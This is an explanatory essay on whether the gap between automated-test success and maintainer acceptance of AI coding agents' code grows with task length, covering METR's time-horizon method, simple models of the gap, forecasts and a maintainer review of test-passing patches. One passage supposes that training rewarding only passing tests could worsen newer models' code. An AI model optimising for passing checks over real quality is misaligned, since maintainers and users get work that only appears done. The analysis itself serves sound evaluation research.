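# Does the gap between benchmark and real-world coding success grow with task length?

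## Time horizons, automated tests and the work they do not check

AI coding agents are language models with tools for reading files, running commands and editing code, so they can take a programming task from a written request to a finished change. Researchers usually grade the agents' work with automated tests, which are short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A solution that passes every test counts as a success. People who maintain real software apply a broader standard, and code that passes every test can still fall short of it.

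In an invented but ordinary case, a user reports that a small library for converting written dates into a standard format crashes on 29 February. An agent given the report and the code copies the library's eighty-line date reader into a new file, adds a special case for leap years to the copy, and redirects some of the program's calls there. A grading script then runs hidden tests, which the agent could not see while it worked, on five leap-year dates and two dozen ordinary ones. The library converts every date correctly, so the benchmark records a success.

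In a live project, the same work would arrive as a pull request, a proposed code change submitted for review. A maintainer, the person who decides which changes enter the project, would probably send it back. The library now has two nearly identical date readers, and anyone who fixes a bug in one has to remember to fix the other. The new file doesn't follow the project's naming rules and has no documentation. It also returns an empty value for an impossible date such as 31 April, which no test covers. The old code raised an error that other people's programs rely on. Programmers use the term technical debt for flaws, like the duplicated reader, that make later changes slower or more error-prone.

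### How a time horizon is made

The best-known measure of progress in coding agents relies on automated tests. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, wanted a scale that could include both a weak model from 2019 and a strong one from today, since ordinary benchmarks go from nearly impossible to nearly solved within a year or two. It therefore rated tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the method, and METR has since changed the tasks more than the procedure.

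The procedure starts with human working times. The original suite had 170 tasks. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes three seconds, and one of the longer ones, rewriting a trading simulator to run on a graphics processor, takes eight hours. METR paid and timed professionals who had about five years' experience on average and knew the field but had never seen the particular code. According to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, they earned extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, answered wrongly or ran past eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or a researcher's estimate if METR has no successful human attempt.

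Each AI system then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail. Some tasks produce a continuous score, such as how much faster the new code runs. For those, METR sets the pass mark at roughly the level that people reached.

Longer tasks bring more failures. METR fits each system's record with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones, with task length on a logarithmic scale:

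$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/H)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task in human time, $p(t)$ is the system's chance of passing, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. $H$ is the time horizon, the length at which the chance is one half. It is the measured horizon because "success" here means passing automated tests. If $\beta$ is 1 and $H$ is eight hours, the system passes 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. The real horizon, $R$, is the length at which a competent maintainer would accept the work from half of the system's attempts.

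In the last step, METR compares systems by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fitting a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time, which is the calendar time it takes for the best systems' horizon to double. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same pace, every 204 days.

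They put more trust in the slope than in any single horizon. If a suite contains easy tasks, every model's horizon rises, which lifts the whole line on a logarithmic plot without changing its slope. An error changes the doubling time only if it grows or shrinks as the tasks get longer or the models newer. The paper's check on SWE-bench Verified shows how that can happen. This widely used benchmark takes its tasks from large open-source projects such as django, and its task lengths are estimates of how long someone who knows the project well would need. Horizons on it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models of the same period on METR's own tasks. The paper suggests this may be because the estimates understate the time an outsider needs by more on the easy tasks than on the hard ones.

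Absolute time horizons also depend heavily on which humans are timed. On a small set of METR's own pull requests, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and the agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. An hour of contractor time therefore corresponded to roughly 3 to 12 minutes of maintainer time. Comparing METR's horizons with records of experts working on their own code will show a large gap even before accounting for the quality of the agents' code.

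### Where the measurements stand

By early 2026 the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the leading models. In a note of March 2026, METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, on a suite of about 230 tasks of which none was longer than 30 hours. This estimate was sensitive to the choice of tasks and the curve fitted to them. Excluding the tasks whose text is public, about 15% of the suite, lowered it to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed a handful of machine-learning problems on which the model did very well. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent horizons by up to 35%. Changing the data so that models passed every task under 15 minutes lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 9, even though this improved on the models' real record, because the curve no longer had to fit a few failures on trivial tasks. METR had also just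 corrected a modelling mistake. The correction cut recent horizons by up to 20% and older ones by less, which made the upward trend slightly less steep.

Data on how long people take are scarcest for tasks of the length the best models now work on. The tasks behind the original trend mostly took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Time Horizon 1.1, the revised suite of January 2026, had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had timed people on only five of them; the other lengths were estimates. Results for models are also incomplete. METR's running list, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, can leave a model out or add it some time after its release, because METR has limited capacity for new measurements.

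METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. The headline figures come from the trade press. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for a horizon of about one human working week for recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. Newsroom America gives a similar doubling time, four months, for the chart before the update. The one-week figure is rough, third-hand and dependent on estimated task lengths, so the doubling time is safer to use.

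Some of the new tasks had human graders. METR's researchers asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems and judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that success on checkable work carries over poorly to work that calls for judgement. But they do not measure the ratio of $H$ to $R$, because both the tasks and the graders changed. Measuring that ratio would require tests and maintainers to grade the same code.

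Two outside re-analyses tested how robust METR's trend is. In one, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human working times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons were far more sensitive, and a systematic error as large as the usual variation between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The post leaves open the possibility that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are, by a margin that grows with task length, and the doubling time would also be wrong.

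Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. He dropped that assumption in an analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes but elsewhere rose much as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Part of the fast growth in measured horizons may come from models crossing that 2-to-30-minute range, regardless of the quality of their code.

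### What a passing test leaves open

These refinements all concern the horizontal axis, task length. The vertical axis is the share of attempts that pass, and the date library's maintainer would disagree with the grading script's results. Tests compare outputs, and much of what a maintainer looks for does not appear in them.

Automated tests do not check whether another programmer can understand the code well enough to trust it. They also miss duplication, as with the copied date reader. Projects have conventions about names, file layout, error handling and which existing helper functions to use, and a change that ignores them makes the code harder for every later reader to follow. Documentation may be missing or still describe the old behaviour. A maintainer can find most of these faults by reading the change. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026),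 maintainers rejected about half of the SWE-bench pull requests that passed the tests, because of code quality and broken conventions.

Other faults are harder to see at review. Tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to write down, so a change can break something else in the program and still pass every test, as in the 31 April case. Some code also works today but is hard to modify, because its parts are so interdependent that changing one means changing several others. A benchmark that ends when the tests pass does not check how easily the code can be changed later.

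These problems plausibly get worse as tasks get longer. A one-line fix leaves little room for duplication or a bad division into parts, whereas a week of work contains hundreds of small design decisions, and later ones build on earlier ones. This is a reason to expect a trend, but it needs evidence, because more capable agents might equally well keep long projects tidy.

### Two questions about length

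"Does the gap grow with task length?" can mean two things, and people often answer one when they have evidence for the other. It can ask whether a maintainer would accept a smaller share of a single model's test-passing solutions as the tasks get longer. It can also ask whether the ratio of measured horizon to real horizon rises as models improve from year to year.

A hypothetical example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a model has a measured horizon of one hour and passes the tests on two thirds of half-hour tasks. If maintainers would accept three quarters of those passing solutions, half of its attempts at half-hour tasks produce acceptable work. Its real horizon is therefore half an hour, and the ratio of measured to real horizon is two. Suppose also that maintainers would accept a smaller share of its passing solutions on longer tasks.

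A later model has a measured horizon of eight hours and passes the tests on two thirds of four-hour tasks. If maintainers would accept three quarters of those passing solutions, the model succeeds on half of four-hour tasks, so its real horizon is four hours. The ratio of measured to real horizon is then two again, however steeply acceptance falls on longer tasks, and both horizons have grown by the same factor. If maintainers would accept only half of the passing solutions, the real horizon is shorter than four hours and the ratio has risen.

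The ratio can also rise even if task length has no effect on acceptance within any model. For example, training that rewards only passing tests might make newer models' code worse at every length. On a curve with $\beta$ equal to 1, a drop in acceptance from 75% to 60% at every length raises the ratio from two to five.

Forecasts depend on the ratio of the measured horizon to the real one. If the ratio stays at two while horizons double every four months, the real horizon reaches any given length four months after the measured one. If the ratio rises, the delay grows with each doubling, and a date read off METR's chart for month-long projects could be wrong by years. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is already widening quickly. But he compares benchmark horizons with companies' internal records, which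 differ in their tasks, the way time is measured and the standard of success, so a widening gap there need not come from faults that tests miss. A review of one model's pull requests can show whether its acceptance rate falls as tasks get longer, but finding the trend in the ratio requires the same kind of review for models released at different times.

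## Two models of the gap and what each predicts

A few lines of algebra show when the ratio of measured to real horizon should rise. Suppose that the share of an agent's attempts that pass the tests halves each time the task gets longer by $H$:

$$p(t)=2^{-t/H}$$

An agent with a measured horizon of one hour then passes the tests on 71% of half-hour tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 25% of two-hour tasks. This curve is simpler than METR's logistic one and crosses 50% at the same task length.

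The conditional acceptance rate $q$ is the share of passing solutions that maintainers accept. The share of all attempts that end in acceptable work is therefore $q$ times $p(t)$, and the real horizon $R$ is the task length at which that product equals one half. This calculation assumes that maintainers would reject any solution that fails the tests. It doesn't require failing tests and failing review to be independent, because $q$ counts only solutions that passed.

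### A constant acceptance rate

In the simplest case, $q$ is the same for a five-minute fix and a week-long rewrite. Setting $q\,2^{-R/H}$ equal to one half and taking logarithms gives

$$R=H\,(1+\log_2 q)$$

In the simplest form of the constant-factor model, if maintainers accept 70% of passing solutions, $\log_2 q$ is about −0.51 and $R$ is 0.49 times $H$. The tests overstate the horizon about twofold whether $H$ is one hour or a hundred hours. Both horizons double in the same time, and the real one stays about one doubling behind.

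The factor depends steeply on $q$. At 90% acceptance, the real horizon is 85% of the measured one. At 60% it is about a quarter, at 55% about a seventh, and at 50% it is zero. Below that, no 50% horizon exists, because maintainers would reject more than half of the agent's attempts even on the shortest tasks, where it passes nearly every test. Such an agent can still be useful to someone who accepts a lower success rate. With $q$ at 45%, a quarter of its attempts produce acceptable work on tasks 0.85 times as long as $H$.

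Improving code quality has an equally large effect. If an agent's acceptance rate rises from 55% to 70%, its real horizon becomes 3.5 times as long, even with no change in its test results. When horizons double every four months, that equals about seven months of progress. The real horizon can therefore grow faster than the measured one for a while if developers train agents to write code that maintainers accept more often.

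METR's data provide an indirect check on the claim that a constant $q$ does not change the trend. For any success curve, $R$ is the length at which the agent passes the tests with probability $1/(2q)$. If $q$ is 62.5%, this probability is 80%, so the real horizon equals METR's 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are several times shorter than 50% horizons but double at nearly the same pace. If maintainers had accepted 62.5% of the passing solutions at every length and from every agent, the real horizon would have shown the same pattern. We cannot tell from test results whether they would have done so.

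A constant $q$ also caps reliability. If maintainers accept 70% of passing solutions at every length, the agent's success rate cannot exceed 70%, however large $H$ grows. METR (2026) warns that people cannot hand over every task shorter than an agent's 50% horizon, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

### Acceptance that falls with length

Now let acceptance start at 100% for very short tasks and halve with every extra $D$ of length, so that $q(t)=2^{-t/D}$. $D$ is the acceptance half-length. The two exponentials multiply into one, and the real horizon follows from adding their rates:

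$$\frac{1}{R}=\frac{1}{H}+\frac{1}{D}\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{H}{R}=1+\frac{H}{D}$$

The real horizon $R$ is always shorter than both $H$ and $D$. If $D$ is much longer than $H$, maintainers rarely find anything to reject at the lengths where the agent passes tests, so $R$ nearly equals $H$. If $D$ is much shorter than $H$, $R$ is close to $D$ and better test results barely change it.

In the second equation, the ratio depends only on how $H$ compares with $D$, not on task length. Acceptance can therefore fall steeply with length for every agent without slowing the real trend. For the earlier pair of models, with measured horizons of one hour and eight hours, the ratio stayed at two when $D$ also grew eightfold. The real trend slows only if $D$ grows more slowly than $H$.

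Real acceptance probably doesn't start at 100%, since a maintainer can reject even a one-line change for ignoring the project's conventions. If it starts at $q_0$ and then halves with every $D$, the two effects combine:

$$R=\frac{1+\log_2 q_0}{1/H+1/D}$$

The fixed part $q_0$ shortens every real horizon by the same factor, and the trend still depends on how fast $D$ grows relative to $H$. A large gap today is therefore weak evidence for the accumulating-defects model, because the gap may consist almost entirely of faults that are as common in short changes as in long ones.

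### A year of progress under each assumption

Suppose an agent starts with $H$ and $D$ both equal to one hour, so its real horizon is 30 minutes, and $H$ doubles every four months. The table shows the real horizon for three growth rates of $D$. It also includes a case in which tests overstate the horizon sevenfold at every date.

| Assumption | Real horizon at the start | After 12 months | Time until it reaches 10 hours |
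|---|---|---|---|
| $D$ doubles every 4 months | 30 minutes | 4 hours | about 17 months |
| $D$ doubles every 8 months | 30 minutes | about 2.1 hours | about 28 months |
| $D$ stays at 1 hour | 30 minutes | 53 minutes | never |
| $H/R$ stays at 7 | 9 minutes | about 1.1 hours | about 25 months |

The measured horizon is eight hours after a year and reaches ten hours after about 13 months. If $D$ grows as fast as the measured horizon, the real horizon takes four more months to reach ten hours. If $D$ doubles half as fast, it takes 14 more months, and the delay grows with project length, reaching two and a half years for a project of one working month (about 167 hours). If $D$ stays at one hour, the real horizon stays below one hour however long the measured one becomes.

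For forecasts of long projects, a modest gap that grows causes more error than a large gap that stays constant. METR (2026) found a roughly sevenfold overstatement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when maintainers reviewed its work. If that factor stays constant, the real horizon trails the measured one by $\log_2 7$, or about 2.8, doublings. That is about 11 months when doublings take four months and about 20 months when they take seven. In the table, the case with the sevenfold gap starts with a real horizon less than a third as long as the others, but it reaches ten hours about three months before the case that starts with a twofold gap and has $D$ doubling every eight months.

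The slowdown is gradual, which makes it hard to catch early. In the accumulating-defects model, the doubling time of $R$ at any moment comes from a weighted average of the other two growth rates:

$$\frac{1}{T_R}=\frac{R}{H}\cdot\frac{1}{T_H}+\frac{R}{D}\cdot\frac{1}{T_D}$$

$T$ is a doubling time, and the weights $R/H$ and $R/D$ add up to one. When $D$ doubles every eight months, the real horizon doubles every 5.3 months at first and every 6.3 months after a year. Its doubling time settles near eight months only much later. The average over the first year is 5.8 months, compared with four for the tests. Estimates of $R$ from a handful of agents would have to be quite precise to show the difference.

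The same formula shows that a single measurement of the gap doesn't determine how fast the real horizon will grow. If a sevenfold gap comes entirely from defects that build up with task length, then $H$ is six times $D$, and the real horizon is already close to its limit. It would double every four months if $D$ keeps pace, every seven months if $D$ doubles every eight months, and every 28 months at first if $D$ has stopped growing.

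Acceptance at each agent's own measured horizon distinguishes them much sooner. In the example, maintainers accept half of the passing solutions to one-hour tasks at the start. A year later the agents' measured horizon is eight hours, and maintainers would accept half of the passing solutions to eight-hour tasks if $D$ has grown as fast as the horizon, about 14% if $D$ has doubled every eight months, and less than 1% if $D$ has not changed. Differences of that size would show up in fairly small samples.

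### How forecasters allow for the gap

In published forecasts, forecasters mostly account for the gap by judging how long a measured time horizon must be for AI to reach a given milestone. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will take over coding completely. Its milestone, the Automated Coder, is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The original version extrapolated METR's time horizons to the length each forecaster thought sufficient. A forecaster who distrusts test results can therefore require a longer horizon instead of discounting the results for poor code.

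These requirements are long and have changed a lot. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he considers necessary from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at the four-month doubling time he now uses. At the same rate, a sevenfold gap in horizon between tests and maintainers would add 11 months. Partly because of the lower requirement and a shorter estimated doubling time, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

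If the ratio of measured to real horizon is constant, the right correction is to multiply the required horizon by that ratio. For example, if the milestone needs a real horizon of two months and tests overstate horizons sevenfold, the measured horizon has to be 14 months. If the ratio grows with the horizon, no fixed multiplier is right for every target. Reaching a real horizon $L$ then requires a measured horizon of $L/(1-L/D)$, which grows without limit as $D$ falls towards $L$. If $D$ is shorter than $L$, no measured horizon is long enough.

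The AI Futures Project acknowledged a version of this problem in its next update, for the second quarter of 2026, writing that it was unclear which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. It didn't attribute this to hidden defects, but a fixed $D$ would produce that result. People also disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially. This matters a lot to a forecast based on $H$, but much less to $R$ if $D$ is shorter than $H$, because the real horizon can't exceed $D$ however quickly $H$ grows.

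The group now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a five-month doubling time for the uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. In principle, uplift already accounts for poor code, because the time engineers spend cleaning up an agent's code reduces the speedup.

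The present speedup is hard to measure. The forecasters' sources range from 1.04 in a METR study, which METR itself thought biased downwards, to 4 in a survey of Anthropic's staff. Much of the evidence on growth comes from two such surveys, but the earlier figure was a median among selected heavy users of the company's coding tool, and the later one was a geometric mean. Engineers who answer a survey this month also may not yet have met the defects that will take time to fix next year. The third method, based on AI companies' revenue, is even less directly tied to the code. All three methods give similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the forecasters find somewhat encouraging. But this agreement is a weak test of whether $H/R$ is stable, because each method relies on parameters chosen by judgement, and the forecasters admit that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

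Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, suggested that alignment and reliable reasoning might become the bottleneck for automated coding, even while agents' narrow technical skill keeps improving. This is close to the accumulating-defects model. Weaknesses in alignment and reasoning have already held uplift down, so the present trend partly includes them. But if useful work needs these qualities as well as technical skill, and one side improves more slowly, the trend will still slow later. Similarly, in the equation for $1/R$, progress in $H$ raises $R$ less and less as $D$ becomes the limit.

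### How well the half-life assumption holds up

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the exponential curve as an explanation of METR's results. He used the hazard rate from survival analysis, which here means an agent's chance of failing in the next minute of a task, given no failure so far, with minutes measured in human working time. If the hazard rate is constant, the agent's success rate halves with each fixed increase in task length. That increase is the agent's half-life, and it equals its 50% horizon.

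Ord's model assumes that a long task consists of many steps, that every step has to succeed, and that the agent doesn't recover from a failed one. Doubling a task's length then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one task has a 25% chance of finishing a task twice as long. Under this model, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord judged close enough given the noise. He compared the curves by eye and called the result suggestive. The model did not fit human results well. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was more than 20%.

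Gus Hamilton (2026) then tried a more flexible curve, the Weibull, in which the hazard can rise or fall along the way. Written in terms of the measured horizon, it is

$$p(t)=2^{-(t/H)^k}$$

When $k$ is 1, this is Ord's half-life model. When $k$ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has got through the early part becomes less likely to fail. Hamilton found $k$ below 1 for every AI system, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest, and about 0.37 for humans. The Weibull curve fitted about as well as METR's logistic, and each was the better choice for seven systems. This persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

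A falling hazard changes the size of the gap. With a constant acceptance rate, the Weibull curve gives

$$R=H\,(1+\log_2 q)^{1/k}$$

With $q$ at 70%, the tests overstate the horizon 2.1 times if $k$ is 1 and 3.3 times if $k$ is 0.6. With $q$ at 55%, they overstate it about 7 times and about 27 times, respectively. The overstatement is larger at the lower $k$ because a curve that declines more slowly on long tasks also drops earlier on short ones, so tasks have to be much shorter to make up for the rejections. Estimates of the ratio are especially unreliable when $q$ is near one half, because $R$ then lies where the agent passes nearly every test, which is the part of the curve researchers know least about. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull as under the logistic, and that researchers cannot tell from the data which is right.

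The doubling time is much less sensitive, because the multiplier in front of $H$ stays the same as long as $k$ doesn't change from one generation of agents to the next. This result doesn't depend on the curves being Weibull. If test success depends only on $t/H$ and acceptance only on $t/D$, then $H/R$ depends only on $H/D$. If $H$ and $D$ both double, both curves stretch to twice their length, and the real horizon also doubles.

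The curve's shape makes little difference in the worked example. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an explanation of METR's curve that doesn't involve a sequence of steps. It treats an attempt like a chess game between the agent and the task, with the task's length as its strength. In the simplest version, the agent's chance of winning is $H/(H+t)$, which is METR's logistic curve with $\beta = 1$. If we use this curve but keep the exponential for acceptance, the real horizon starts at 27 minutes instead of 30. After a year it is 3.7 hours, 1.9 hours or 51 minutes, compared with 4 hours, 2.1 hours and 53 minutes in the table.

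Some evidence suggests that the shape of the success curve has been stable. Ord observed that $k$ has barely changed as AI systems improved, and that the progress came from a lower hazard across the whole task. When METR compared ways of fitting its data, a logistic curve with one slope for all systems predicted held-out tasks better than curves with a separate slope for each system. Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled Ord because its 50% horizon was very good but its 80% horizon was only average, which should mean a lower $k$. Hamilton's fit did not find a lower $k$, and Ord suspects noise.

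The flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is a more serious complication, because a small drop in success rate there produces a large drop in the time horizon. The same acceptance rate would produce a large ratio for an agent whose horizon is just above that range and a smaller one for an agent well past it. The maintainers' review behind the sevenfold figure put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about 50 minutes by tests and 8 minutes by maintainers, so most of that drop lies within the flat stretch. The review used a different benchmark, whose difficulty curve may differ, but the ratio could still shrink for later agents without any improvement in their code, once both horizons are above that range.

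### What a falling curve cannot show about a single task

Hamilton and Ord both take a $k$ below 1 to mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. METR's data can't establish that. Suppose that for half of all tasks, the agent's chance of success halves with every hour of length, and that it never fails the other half. It passes 75% of one-hour tasks, 62.5% of two-hour tasks and 56% of three-hour tasks. Each added hour cuts the pass rate by a smaller proportion (25%, 17%, then 10%), which looks like a falling hazard even though the hazard is constant within every task. This happens because the long tasks that the agent passes are mostly from the half it never fails. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

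Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the problem is general. Given the right mixture of easy and hard tasks, a Weibull curve with $k$ below 1 fits equally well whether the hazard within tasks is constant, falling or rising. Better data of the same sort would not distinguish these cases, but repeated attempts at the same task can, under further assumptions. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two independent attempts at a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one attempt at a two-hour task succeeds. If the hazard rises within the task, the single task with the same chance of success is shorter than two hours.

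Across the leading systems in METR's newer data release, Zhao's median estimate corresponds to a task about 1.4 times as long, compared with 1.3 times in the older release. Both suggest a rising hazard, as one would expect if early mistakes make later ones more likely, but the evidence is not firm. In the older release, the result held for all five leading systems even when Zhao compared only attempts from separate batches. In the newer release, it depends on the source of the human times, and it was not clear for any of the ten leading systems when he used only tasks that METR had timed people on. The pattern could also arise because a task that takes people twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent. Distinguishing between these explanations requires experiments that lengthen the same task.

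*How Fast Do Agents Rot? (2026)* describes a controlled test that varied task length directly, using 10,664 attempts at artificially generated tasks. In 28 of 36 combinations of AI system and task, success fell by a constant fraction per unit of length, as in Ord's original exponential model. In most of the others, strong systems stayed nearly perfect up to a critical length and then failed abruptly. The type of task affected the rate of decline almost as much as the AI system did. The exponential model is therefore a reasonable default for repetitive work, though the test covered decision-making rather than writing software.

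None of these analyses measures $D$. Their hazard is the chance of a failure that an automatic check detects, and a copied function or a misleading name does not cause such a failure. The exponential form of $q(t)$ is an assumption by analogy, and an agent's hazard could fall for visible mistakes while rising for hidden ones.

### What error recovery does to the formulas

Ord's mechanism leaves out recovery, but agents now notice and repair many of their own mistakes. If an agent repairs a constant share $c$ of the mistakes that tests would reveal, its hazard from those mistakes falls by that share and $H$ becomes $H/(1-c)$. Repairing a share $d$ of the hidden defects likewise turns $D$ into $D/(1-d)$. The equations keep their form, and the effect on the gap depends on which kind of mistake the agent repairs.

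When $H$ and $D$ both start at one hour, as before, the real horizon $R$ is 30 minutes and the ratio is two. If an agent learns to repair three quarters of both kinds of mistake, $R$ rises to two hours and the ratio stays at two. If it repairs three quarters of the visible mistakes and none of the hidden ones, $H$ rises to four hours but $R$ rises only to 48 minutes, so the ratio rises to five. If it repairs three quarters of the hidden mistakes and none of the visible ones, $R$ also rises to 48 minutes, but its test results don't change and the ratio falls to 1.25.

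The second case could plausibly widen the gap, because an agent can notice an error from a failing test but gets no such signal from a clumsy design. Recovery also seems to depend on how easy the work is to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the horizon on easy-to-verify tasks at around 20 times the one on METR's suite. But agents can also fix problems that tests don't reveal. An agent lengthens $D$ when it rereads its changes, removes duplication and restructures a module before adding to it.

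Recovery can also change the shape of the acceptance curve. If agents leave small defects alone but clean up the code once it becomes hard to work with, acceptance might fall at first and then level off. If it levels off at 60%, the ratio rises to about 3.8 and stops there even if $D$ never grows, and the real horizon resumes doubling as fast as the measured one. If it levels off at 40%, the real horizon cannot exceed 2.6 times $D$.

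Without such tidying, early defects may cause later ones. If acceptance falls as $2^{-(t/D)^2}$, slowly at first and then quickly, the real horizon still cannot exceed $D$, but this limit is harder to detect from short tasks. When $H$ is a quarter of $D$, the horizon measured by tests is only 6% longer than the real one, compared with 25% under the simple exponential.

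## What maintainers accept among solutions that pass the tests

Estimating the conditional acceptance rate $q$ requires someone to read code that has passed its tests and judge whether a real project would accept it. METR published the most direct such study in March 2026, which is the source of the sevenfold figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that AI agents had written for old issues in those projects. After correcting for the reviewers' inconsistency, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that had passed the benchmark's tests.

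### How the review worked

The researchers were Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They used SWE-bench Verified and recruited maintainers by cold email: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The models' test scores on these 95 were close to their scores on all 500, so the sample wasn't unusually easy or hard.

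The patches came from the research group Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models: the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the tests. METR used the 31 that had failed to check whether the tests fail good patches. Maintainers would have accepted a failed patch for only one of the 27 issues involved. METR didn't pick these patches at random, but the result supports its assumption that a maintainer would reject any patch that fails the tests.

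Maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of their projects restored to their state when each issue was open. They were paid by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. They saw the patches in waves that never repeated an issue within the same wave. A later regression showed no sign that having seen an issue before made them harsher or more lenient.

METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each patch. This matters because knowing the author changes the verdict. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a survey from October 2026, asked reviewers how willing they were to accept, without further explanation, changes that had passed a project's automated checks. For refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does, 146 respondents rated an AI-generated change lower than a human one and 21 rated it higher. For added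 tests, 81 rated the AI-generated change lower and 39 rated it higher. METR's blinding was imperfect, since AI code has recognisable patterns and a maintainer might remember a human patch that the project had merged years before.

Some of the rules favoured the agents. Maintainers ignored missing tests, though in a real project they would often send a change back for lacking them, and the researchers deleted stray debugging files before the review. But the maintainers worked without the automated style and regression checks they normally rely on.

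### The golden baseline

METR also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. Maintainers accepted only 68% of them, but on average rated them about 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that many were rejected over finishing touches on which reviewers differ. METR calls the 68% figure the golden baseline and divides every acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its attempts accepted scores 50%.

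On average, the five models passed the tests on about 56% of issues, and maintainers accepted about 21% of all attempts. The raw acceptance rate among passing patches is therefore about 37%, and the correction raises $q$ to about 55%. The baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so it could plausibly lie anywhere from 54% to 80%, and the corrected $q$ could be as low as 47% or as high as 69%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty. In the simplest constant-factor model, the real horizon is nearly half the measured one if $q$ is 69%, and there is no real horizon if $q$ is 47%.

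Dividing by the baseline corrects only for good patches that reviewers reject. If reviewers also mistakenly accepted 10% of unacceptable patches, the corrected rate would fall from 55% to about 47%.

### What the maintainers objected to

After the correction, the average gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance was 24.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Across the three projects, the gap was 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. One person reviewed everything for Sphinx and another reviewed everything for pytest, so some of that variation may reflect the reviewers' personal standards.

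Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: poor code quality, damage to other code, or a failure of core functionality. A core functionality failure means the patch passed the tests but had bugs or didn't properly fix the reported problem. These failures made up a meaningful share of the rejections, so the gap isn't only about style. It isn't mainly due to fussy maintainers either. When METR counted a patch as successful if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, about 85% of the human patches passed, but the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

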